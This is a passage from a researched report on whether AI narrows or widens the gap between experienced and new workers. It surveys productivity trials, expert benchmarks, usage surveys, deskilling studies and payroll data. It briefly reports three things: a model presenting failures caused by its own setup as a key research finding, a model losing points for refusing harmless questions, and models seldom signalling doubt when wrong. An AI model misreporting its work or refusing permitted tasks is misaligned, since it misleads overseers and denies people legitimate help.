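None of these three experiments directly measures the value of experience. Noy and Zhang, like Dell'Acqua and colleagues, compared people by initial score, while Cruces and colleagues compared them by education. Initial scores may not reflect experience, since a veteran can score lower than a recent graduate on a set exercise.

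Two large studies measured how AI coding assistants affected programmers' output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials tested the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which completed code as the developer typed. Developers who used it finished about 26% more pull requests (packages of code submitted for review), with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied CodeFuse, an AI coding assistant at the Chinese technology company Ant Group. The study compared 335 programmers in two departments that received CodeFuse with similar programmers drawn from 884 in other departments, and estimated that the tool raised the number of lines of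 code written by 55%.

| Workers and how researchers divided them | Gain for the weaker or newer group | Gain for the stronger or more experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Support agents, by skill | 36% more problems resolved an hour (weakest fifth) | None (strongest fifth) |
| Support agents, by tenure | 0.7 more problems resolved an hour (under one month) | None (over one year) |
| Consultants, by initial score | 43% higher quality | 17% higher quality |
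| Microsoft developers, by tenure | 27–39% more output (below the median) | 8–13% more output (above the median) |
| Microsoft developers, by rank | 21–40% more output | 7–16% more output |
| Ant Group programmers, by work experience | 67% more code (one year or less) | Positive but not statistically significant (over one year) |

At Microsoft, the differences between the groups were mostly small enough to be due to chance. The median tenure was between two and four years, and some short-tenure developers may have had long careers elsewhere. At Ant Group, the departments may have differed in ways that the matching missed. Lines of code are also a poor measure of senior work, because a good programmer often solves a problem by writing less code.

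A 55-year-old could belong to any group in the table. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) did examine age in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They asked programmers to build a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with Copilot finished in about half the time. Less experienced programmers gained more, but so did older ones, so a benefit for beginners is not necessarily a benefit for the young. However, the older programmers who gained more were aged 25 to 44, so the result is not evidence about workers near retirement.

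### Where AI helped the strong or slowed the experienced

AI widened the performance gap among small-business owners in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports an experiment with 640 people who ran farms, restaurants, clothing shops and other businesses. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help through WhatsApp, while the others received ordinary training guides. Over about two and a half months, the adviser had no statistically significant effect on average revenue and profit. But owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

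Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, their results differed because they used the advice differently. The weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which could raise costs or reduce revenue without solving the underlying problem. The stronger owners tended to pick advice that suited their business. This supports Beck's view that judgement gains value, but the researchers divided owners by past results, so someone with a good location could be in the stronger group after a single year in business.

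A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI favours experienced workers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers did 246 tasks on established software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI than when they couldn't.

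The developers did not notice the delay. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Much of the public debate relies on experienced workers' own accounts of how much AI helps them, and those accounts could be wrong by a similar margin.

The trial by Becker and colleagues included no beginners, so it can't show whether veterans gain less from AI than beginners do. AI might have slowed a newcomer to the same projects even more, or saved them days of reading. One participant worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. A developer who already knows such a project well may make a change faster than they could explain it to an AI and correct the result.

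METR began a second study in August 2025, when many developers had moved on to coding agents. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, and that 47 new recruits took 4% less. Neither result is statistically significant. The plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits. The recruits were not beginners either, since the median developer in the study had ten years' experience.

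The true savings were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose ten tasks are equally long, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. If the developer submits only the first six, the study measures a saving of 5%, but the real saving is 23%. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

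*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's later analysis of the same data, estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. It cannot include the tasks that developers never submitted. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up, but thinks it likely that they were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is no longer a good reason to think that AI slows experienced developers down.

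### Why the results differ

Levelling is most likely when good answers already exist and the tool can pass them on. Most problems that reach a customer-support agent have already been solved by another agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on relatively rare problems, which a single agent seldom sees but which do appear across thousands of agents' chats. By contrast, the right answer for a Kenyan shopkeeper who asks whether to cut prices depends on that shop's costs, customers and competitors.

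The results also depend on who catches AI's mistakes and whether the researchers count the harm from mistakes that are missed. Suppose a task takes a veteran 60 minutes and a beginner 120. AI can draft it in 10 minutes, but one draft in five contains a serious mistake. The veteran spends 10 minutes checking each draft and redoes the bad ones by hand, which takes 10 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes on average. The beginner can't spot the mistakes and hands in every draft after 10 minutes.

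If researchers stop timing at that point, AI saves the beginner 92% of the time and the veteran only 47%. But if each missed mistake takes up four hours of a colleague's time, the beginner's work takes 10 + 0.2 × 240 = 58 minutes in total, and the two save about the same share of time. If each mistake takes up ten hours, the total is 130 minutes, which is longer than the beginner would have taken without AI.

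Gambacorta and colleagues counted lines of code, which leaves out most of the harm from mistakes. Otis and colleagues measured revenue and profit, which include losses from following bad advice. This may partly explain why beginners looked good in the first study and weak performers looked bad in the second. The experiment with consultants shows that even skilled people can miss errors, and that AI could make their performance worse on work beyond GPT-4's abilities. In discussing the experimental evidence, the OECD (2025) also lists users' expertise and their ability to evaluate AI's output among the conditions for gains.

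Experts sometimes have little room to improve. If graders mark a document out of seven, a writer who already scores six can improve by at most 17%, while one who scores four can improve by up to 75%. In customer support, the AI assistant offered the best agents suggestions based on work like their own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents' quality fell slightly because the suggestions distracted them, or because they accepted an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

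Some experts also gained little because they hardly used the tool. At Ant Group, senior programmers asked CodeFuse for help about 70% less often than juniors, but accepted its suggestions at almost the same rate. Gambacorta and colleagues infer that the suggestions were useful to seniors, who didn't ask for enough of them. This is plausible but unproven, because seniors may have asked only when they expected a good answer. Cui and colleagues found a similar reluctance at Microsoft, where 72% of longer-serving developers eventually tried Copilot, compared with 82% of newer ones. Such reluctance may be temporary, since experienced support agents were slower to follow the assistant's suggestions at first, but within months followed them about as often as new agents did.

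Who gains most in the future may depend mainly on the type of tool. The support assistants, ChatGPT and the early version of Copilot all proposed text for a person to approve. In Ide and Talamàs's model, this kind of AI helps the least knowledgeable most. The larger gains for less skilled workers therefore fit the model, but they do not test what it predicts for AI that works alone. A coding agent returns a finished change, which leaves the worker to specify the task and judge the result. Beginners might gain even more from this because they no longer have to write the code, or they might gain less because checking a whole change takes more knowledge than checking a line.

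METR's second study cannot show whether experienced workers gain more than beginners, since its participants were experienced. Non-experimental data give some support to the view that they do, even from before AI agents became common. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, up to the end of 2024, beginners used AI for more of their code than experienced programmers did, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

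### Why veterans' pay need not fall

Even if AI greatly narrows the gap between new and experienced workers, it does not have to lower experienced workers' pay. Suppose each problem that a support agent resolves is worth $10 to the company. Without AI, a new agent produces $18 of value an hour and an experienced agent produces $25. After two months with AI, the new agent also produces $25, a gain of 39%. The experienced agent still produces $25, so the company has as much reason to pay for that work as before.

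But the value of each resolved problem could fall once agents resolve more of them. Suppose half the agents are new and half are experienced, the company keeps them all, and AI also raises the veterans' output by 10%, to 2.75 problems an hour. Total output rises by 22%. With the price elasticity e from the claims-adjuster example, the price falls to 1.22^(−1/e) of its old level. At e = 2, a veteran's work is worth about $24.90 an hour, almost the same as before, even though new agents' percentage gain in output was nearly four times as large. At e = 0.5, it is worth about $18.45, a fall of 26%. How much demand grows matters far more to the veteran than new agents' larger percentage gain in output.

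A smaller percentage gain can also be worth more money. Suppose a junior developer's work is worth $4,000 a month and a senior's is worth $16,000, and AI raises their output by 39% and 13%, the highest of the Microsoft estimates by tenure. The junior's work is now worth $1,560 more a month and the senior's $2,080 more. The senior now produces 3.25 times as much as the junior instead of four times as much, but the difference in the value of their work has grown by $520 a month.

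These calculations assume that juniors and seniors do the same work, as they do in most of the experiments. Lichtinger points out that in a law firm, a junior associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients and develops legal strategy. If both drafted memos in an experiment, the junior might well gain more from AI. But AI could also leave the firm with little for juniors to do, as in Yegge's example. The firm might then advertise fewer junior jobs, and experiments that only measure the output of workers who are given a tool would not detect this.

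Competition from new entrants can also lower experienced workers' pay, as in Autor and Thompson's model. An experienced support agent asking for a pay rise would have less bargaining power once AI had made it much cheaper to train a replacement.

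## Tests that set AI against experienced professionals

If AI can do an experienced worker's job unaided, the employer doesn't need to train a replacement. The grey-beard claim assumes that AI can't, because it lacks what long practice teaches. Researchers have tested this by giving AI models the same kind of work as experienced professionals. AI has approached or overtaken them on some tasks with a clear brief, but does worse when it has to work out what a result means or be right every time.

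### Finished work, judged blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of occupations. The researchers recruited professionals from 44 mostly desk-based occupations, with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. They turned real pieces of work into tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average. Other members of the same occupation then compared two unlabelled versions, one by a professional and one by an AI model, and chose the better one or called a tie.

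On the 220 tasks graded this way, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Several generations of models have followed it, so current ones would probably do better. Graders most often preferred the human's work because the models had not fully followed the instructions, and following instructions is a skill that does not take 14 years to learn. GPT-5 lost mainly through formatting errors, and a prompt telling it to check its work thoroughly raised its win rate by five percentage points.

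No beginners took part, so the results don't show how much the professionals' experience helped them. If recent graduates would have done equally well, AI has matched a competent worker but not specifically a veteran.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are uneven. Their own test has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November 2026, though it did badly at software engineering. Their choice of fields suits people who want to track the best models, but GDPval's choice is more useful for studying experienced workers in general, because few of them design chips.

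### Judgement in research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the last one. This is closer to the skill that Beck and Yegge expect to gain value than producing a good document to a clear brief. The test uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as selecting training data, and compares models with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem. The same coding agent ran the experiments for both experts and models, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised AI chip.

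Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing AI models and experts needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, so a result that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. The estimate is rough because there were few problems, and the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. GPT-4, released in 2023, had an efficiency of 0.03 on the same scale. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

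This is strong evidence against the view that judgement will remain with people who have years of practice. But every problem came with a quick, reliable score, which most senior work lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts, unlike the model, had the score to guide them.

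None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. But the experts were better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between repeated runs and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

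TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related ability by having models compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for a coin toss. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also did not measure which proposals would succeed, so the researchers' preferences could be wrong.

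AI may be able to learn this kind of judgement from records of past decisions, even when nobody wrote down the reasons. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, gave language models extra training on journals' publication decisions and had them rate research pitches in management. Eleven leading models without this training did barely better than chance. The trained models outperformed both these and human experts, but they may have learned what was in fashion at the journals as well as good judgement.

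Many employers have similar records. An insurer has thousands of settled claims, and an AI trained on them may capture an adjuster's tacit feel for who is liable. This is how AI could codify tacit knowledge, as Catrinescu's model assumes. But a company that has entered a foreign market only twice has almost nothing to train an AI on.

### Work without a complete brief

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

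The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, which was not enough to hand over any of the tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that again none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

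The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 showed a similar weakness in TasteVal when it failed to repeat experiments. In both cases, the model accepted a result that a good researcher would have questioned.

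Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first try. Staff now partly automate that work. On the remaining tasks, the models are held to the standard of an Epoch employee, which a capable 26-year-old might meet. Their failures therefore show that Epoch still needs people, but don't show that those people need long experience.

The ORGWorld test simulates nine-hour workdays in which a model must handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. How much of a job an employer can hand over to AI therefore depends heavily on the model.

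### Unreliable output and the demand for checkers

AI can outdo experts at research and still get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. The paper measures how often models were right on a single try, and how often they would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

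| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct | All 16, maths and rule-following | All 16, reading images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

Opus 5.5, which beat the experts in TasteVal, has the lowest scores in the table. It lost about four points because it refused to answer harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models should fail less often in ordinary use. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers, and such mistakes matter less in jobs that mainly involve text.

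Human raters also made mistakes on these questions. They got 90.8% of the original versions right on a single try, which is below the best models' scores. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people were consistent. If a person made mistakes at random at that rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The results therefore show that models are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than people.

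Because the models are inconsistent, employers can't tell in advance which outputs are wrong, so someone still has to check them. The models often give no warning. On questions they got wrong, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI model's version. GPT-5 took about five minutes and beat the human 39% of the time. If the professional redoes every task that GPT-5 does not win, the average time is 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves only 11%. If the model won 90% of the time, the average would fall to about 154 minutes, and checking would make up 70% of it. Even with a model that always won, one professional could handle only three and a half times as many tasks, as long as the employer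 required the same checks.

Employers will probably stop insisting that professionals check AI output for some work. A check takes about $86 of a professional's time. If one output in 100 contains a serious mistake and the checker always catches it, checking saves money when the mistake would cost more than $8,600. If one in 1,000 does, the mistake would have to cost more than $86,000. As AI becomes more reliable, demand for checkers should therefore last longest where mistakes are most expensive, as in medicine or large construction projects.

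Checking AI output doesn't always take experience. Anyone can recount the mugs in a picture, but it takes some knowledge of AI experiments to see that missing answers came from a badly chosen limit. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2026) writes that the model's remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts and are harder to describe. If that is right, fewer outputs will need correction, but a larger share of the corrections will need an expert.

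AI could also do some of the checking. An automated grader in the GDPval study agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). But different models tend to fail on the same questions, so a second model might approve the first one's mistake. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same one of four versions but mostly answered the other three correctly.

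### What the tests leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. They also supplied the full context, which workers often have to find for themselves. In a separate experiment, they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing.

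Most of the tests also begin after someone has identified the problem. A client who asks for a better sales forecast may need to change its prices instead, and an experienced consultant might notice this before starting the forecast. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, so coming up with possibilities may not be the hard part.

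A test of ability cannot show who should be accountable for a decision. Even if a model judged insurance claims better than any adjuster, customers might still be entitled to have a person explain why their claim was refused, though that person would not need to be an experienced adjuster.

People learn a company's history, clients and systems by working there for years, and that knowledge loses much of its value when they change employers. A company has good reason to keep a 58-year-old who remembers why its billing system treats one client differently, but another company has no reason to hire that person for knowing this.

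## How veterans and newcomers use AI at work

Older workers use AI less than younger ones do, but experienced programmers seem to get more out of it than beginners. These findings come from surveys, usage logs and stored code, which record what people do when no researcher has set the task. These sources show less reliably than experiments what caused a difference.

### Use and attitudes by age

Fewer than 18% of American workers aged 50 to 64 used AI at work, compared with nearly 30% of those aged 18 to 29 and more than 30% of those aged 30 to 49. These figures come from a study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, cited in *Is AI Causing More Early Retirements?* by AARP, an advocacy organisation for older Americans. They are early figures, since the study first appeared in 2024. By 2026, about 23% of workers aged 50 and over said they used AI in their work to at least some extent, but that survey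 asked a different question, so use may have grown less than the two figures suggest.

AI use is highest among workers aged 30 to 49, many of whom have twenty years' experience, so it does not fall steadily with age. The gap is between late-career workers and everyone else, rather than between experienced workers and beginners.

Broad differences in jobs seem to explain only a small part of the gap in AI use between older and younger workers, which is about twelve percentage points. On LinkedIn, about 49% of workers aged 50 and over are in jobs that AI is unlikely to disrupt, compared with 42% of younger workers. If 15% of people in those jobs and 40% of people in all other jobs used AI, whatever their age, then 28% of older workers and 29% of younger ones would use it, a gap of less than two points. Finer differences between jobs could explain more, since programmers use AI heavily and many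 of them are young. But Alexander Bick, of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, says that older workers lag even among the highly educated.

Bick's own explanation is that older workers have less time to benefit from learning a new tool. Someone six months from retirement may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. This is less convincing for a 52-year-old, because learning to use a chatbot costs far less than the $60,000 retraining course in the earlier example. If learning takes 20 hours and then saves an hour a week, the worker recovers that time in 20 weeks. Lack of training may matter more, since many more workers over 50 want AI training than have had any.

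Dislike of AI is not an obvious explanation either. In a survey that AARP published in May 2026, 24% of workers aged 50 and over saw AI as a threat to their line of work and 19% saw it as an opportunity. But in August 2026 Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, reported that nearly half of Generation X (born between 1965 and 1980) felt positive about their company's use of AI, compared with about a third of Generation Z (born from 1997). The Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *越年长越看好AI？* (2026) (roughly, "The older you are, the more you like AI?") adds that Generation Z is still much more likely to use AI tools.

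The younger workers worried most that AI would reduce the number of entry-level jobs. Chris Martin, an economist at Glassdoor, says people in more senior positions have a little more protection. The results probably leave out older people who have already retired or lost their jobs because of AI, and those people might have been less positive.

Anthropic (2026) found a similar difference by career stage in a survey of about 9,700 people who use Claude regularly. Of all the groups, early-career workers said AI could do the largest share of their work, and they worried most about losing their jobs. Experienced workers were more likely to name judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. They may be underestimating AI, given how well recent models did against experts on the TasteVal research problems. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American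 workers. Because the survey covered only Claude users, it can't explain why other people don't use AI.

### How experienced programmers use AI

Programmers leave an unusually good record of their work because many store their code on the public website GitHub. Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a program to distinguish AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) from human-written ones. They applied it to about 31 million contributions that some 160,000 developers in six countries made between 2019 and 2024. The Utrecht University report on who gains from AI in programming is based on this research.

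AI wrote an estimated 37% of the code of American developers who had just joined GitHub and 27% of the code of the most experienced. Daniotti et al. compared each developer's output at different times. When senior developers went from no AI-written code to 29% (the American average at the end of 2024), they made about 6.2% more contributions. They also tried more new combinations of libraries (packages of ready-made code). Early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain.

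This seems to conflict with the trials at Microsoft, where newer developers appeared to gain more from AI. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI's code and spot its mistakes. But the studies also measured experience differently. The Microsoft trials used years at the company, while Daniotti et al. used years on GitHub, so someone who had written banking software for 25 years but joined GitHub last month would count as a newcomer. Daniotti et al. also counted contributions without judging their quality. And their detection program may miss AI code that a veteran has thoroughly rewritten, so the study may underestimate how much veterans use AI.

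Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied how developers work with Cursor, the code editor that most of the developers in METR's first trial used. The data covered 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a summary of the study in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. For every additional 6.6 years of work experience, developers were 6% more likely to accept code that Cursor's agent had written. The difference remained when Sarkar compared people with the same role and seniority in the same sector, so it seems to reflect experience and not just rank.

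With autocompletion the pattern was the opposite, and less experienced developers accepted more of the suggestions. A plausible reason is that autocompletion proposes the next few lines of code the programmer has already begun, and a veteran often knows what those lines should be. An agent starts from a written request, and its code is more likely to be acceptable if the request is clear. Experienced developers were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to have the agent make a plan before it wrote any code, and people who planned first accepted more of what it produced.

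The two published summaries differ on how often experienced developers asked the agent to explain code. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that they were slightly less likely to do so. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that they asked for both explanation and planning more often.

A high acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean the code was good. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, though they are presumably worse at judging it. They may have asked for simpler things or missed the faults. Veterans probably accept code for better reasons, but the acceptance rate alone can't show that. Sarkar did find that companies completed 39% more code changes once the agent became Cursor's default, and that they did not undo more of them in the next six months. That result is for whole companies,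 so it doesn't show which workers produced the gain. The agent was released in November 2024, and newer ones may depend less on a well-written request.

Experienced developers say they care about software quality as well as speed when they work with AI agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines observations of 13 experienced developers with a survey of 99 others. In the survey, 67 said they valued some aspect of quality, such as whether the software was correct or easy to read, and 35 mentioned faster development. One developer, who was on disability after a career of more than 25 years, said agents had made it possible to code again.

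AI has not yet reduced the time people spend checking quality. MIT Sloan describes a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autocompletion and two kinds of agent together raised coding activity by 180%. The number of finished products did not rise as much, because people still had to review the code. If a team used to spend 20% of its time on review, reviewing 2.8 times as much code at the same speed would take 56%. This could raise demand for experienced engineers if beginners can't review code as well.

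### Experience with AI itself

Workers with long careers may be new to AI, while a 24-year-old colleague may have used it every day for three years. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The longer-standing users were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several steps and less likely to hand over a whole task. Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was 3 points among people doing the same kinds of task, and 4 points after also accounting for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

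These users may have improved with practice. But early users could have been better at this kind of work from the start, and people who got poor results may have given up before six months had passed. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. At most, the figures suggest that late starters have a modest disadvantage.

Veterans who take up AI late can also gain experience with it quickly. People who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, which adds up to more than 500 hours in six months. A newcomer to a trade needs decades to match a veteran's experience. If experience with AI and experience in a trade both improve results, a veteran who is new to AI should find it easier to catch up than a newcomer to the trade would. Many workers over 50 still haven't taken up AI, so they don't get this benefit.

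The product people use also affects how they work with AI, whatever their experience. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages in ordinary chats with Claude, while the median Claude Code session for the same job had one human message. If a study finds that younger workers hand over more to AI, the reason might only be that they use different software.

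### Whether experts lose skill

Experts who work with AI can get less practice at working alone. The main evidence that this harms their skill is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which covered 1,443 procedures at four centres. After the centres introduced AI, doctors working without it found growths in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than before. Catrinescu gives a plausible range of 16 to 105 fewer. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the procedures, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of finding a growth.

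Detection may have fallen for reasons other than lost skill. Once the clinics had AI, they used it for some patients and not for others. If they tended to use it for patients more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths to find. A heavier workload could also have lowered detection. A comparison with similar clinics that never introduced AI would help rule this out, and a trial that gave AI to randomly chosen doctors and later took it away would be better. Four centres are also too few to show how common such a loss is. Because all the doctors were experienced, the study can't show whether veterans lose more skill than beginners.

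Finding a growth on a screen is a different skill from choosing a software design or advising a client. It depends on constant attention, which a doctor may relax when AI is also checking the screen. Skills that people use less often might decline more slowly, or they might decline unnoticed because nobody counts the missed opportunities.

For beginners, the greater risk is that they never acquire the skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent, which edited their code directly, or a chatbot, which left them to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent did better on the initial task but understood their code less well, and using the agent had not prepared them to extend the code without it. Students who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least.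 Students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

Beginners can also use AI in ways that help them learn. ITPro reports on an Anthropic study in which some people generated code and then figured out how it worked, or asked for explanations as they went. They took longer than others but understood more. An employer who rewards only speed therefore discourages beginners from learning.

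### Who reviews, teaches and learns

Seniors used to catch some of these gaps in understanding when they reviewed juniors' work. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed people in South Korea about what has happened to this kind of review. In March 2026 they spoke to six senior software engineers, each with at least six years' experience, and eight juniors, who were students or recent graduates and had not yet started their careers.

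Most of the seniors said AI now did the simple coding and debugging they would once have given to a junior. A startup founder had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and saw "no impact whatsoever". He doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (roughly $70) a month. In Ide's model, novices work in exchange for training. If the founder is right, juniors now have almost nothing to offer him in return.

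However, he was speaking less than a year after the juniors left, which is too soon for a company to run short of seniors. He had started his own career with the same kind of work, writing code to order and debugging it every day as a part-time developer.

Another senior engineer, at a mid-sized game company, said that generating code now took little effort but verifying it still took a lot. The seniors therefore still had plenty to review, but more of it came from AI. Juniors can learn when a senior corrects their code and explains the mistake, but they don't get that chance when the senior corrects an AI agent's code alone.

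One senior and one junior independently described the missing knowledge in nearly the same way, as knowing what not to do. The junior had seen only good examples and said he could not recognise bad ones. The grey-beard claim depends on this kind of tacit knowledge.

The juniors had missed some of this practice before they looked for a job. One tried to do his university assignments without AI, but gave up when everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect marks. He felt he had learned much more in a course where AI couldn't do the assignments than in a similar one where it could, but he got the same grade in both, so an employer couldn't tell the difference from his grades.

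Some of the seniors were not worried about their own position. The founder said his generation could judge AI's output because of its long experience, and that the next generation would not be able to. But he called the question of who would become the next senior "a serious problem" and said nobody had a solution. Another senior expected that children who grow up building things with AI would already work at a senior level, and described today's juniors as "a bit in-between".

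Yu and Moon recruited only 14 people, through their own contacts, so their study can't show how common these experiences are. Because none of the juniors had started their careers, the evidence about teaching at work comes almost entirely from seniors. One engineer at a large company gave a different account, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, but with AI available. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors at large companies, while startups are more likely to assign work by whatever is most efficient at the time.

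A senior at another mid-sized company described how it teaches newcomers. Their first task is as small as adding a missing full stop to a live product. They submit the change, have a colleague review it and take it through every stage of release. They then get larger tasks without being told how to do them, and finally must find a problem themselves and try to solve it. An agent could add the full stop in seconds, so the company is using its engineers' time to train the newcomer.

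## Payroll and register data on employment by age

If many employers have stopped hiring newcomers and now rely on experienced workers using AI, payroll records should show it. These records cover millions of workers, whether or not they use AI, but they list workers' ages and not their experience. They show a clear fall in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, but there is only weak evidence that older workers have gained.

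### The American payroll data

The best-known figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers with more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed employers that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. (Erik Brynjolfsson also worked on the customer-support study, with different co-authors.)

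They sorted occupations into quintiles by AI exposure, using the common version of the score from *GPTs are GPTs*. The most exposed quintile includes chief executives, customer-service representatives, accountants and software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides.

Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed quintile, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (89 rather than 110 for every 100 workers at the start). By the same measure,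 the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

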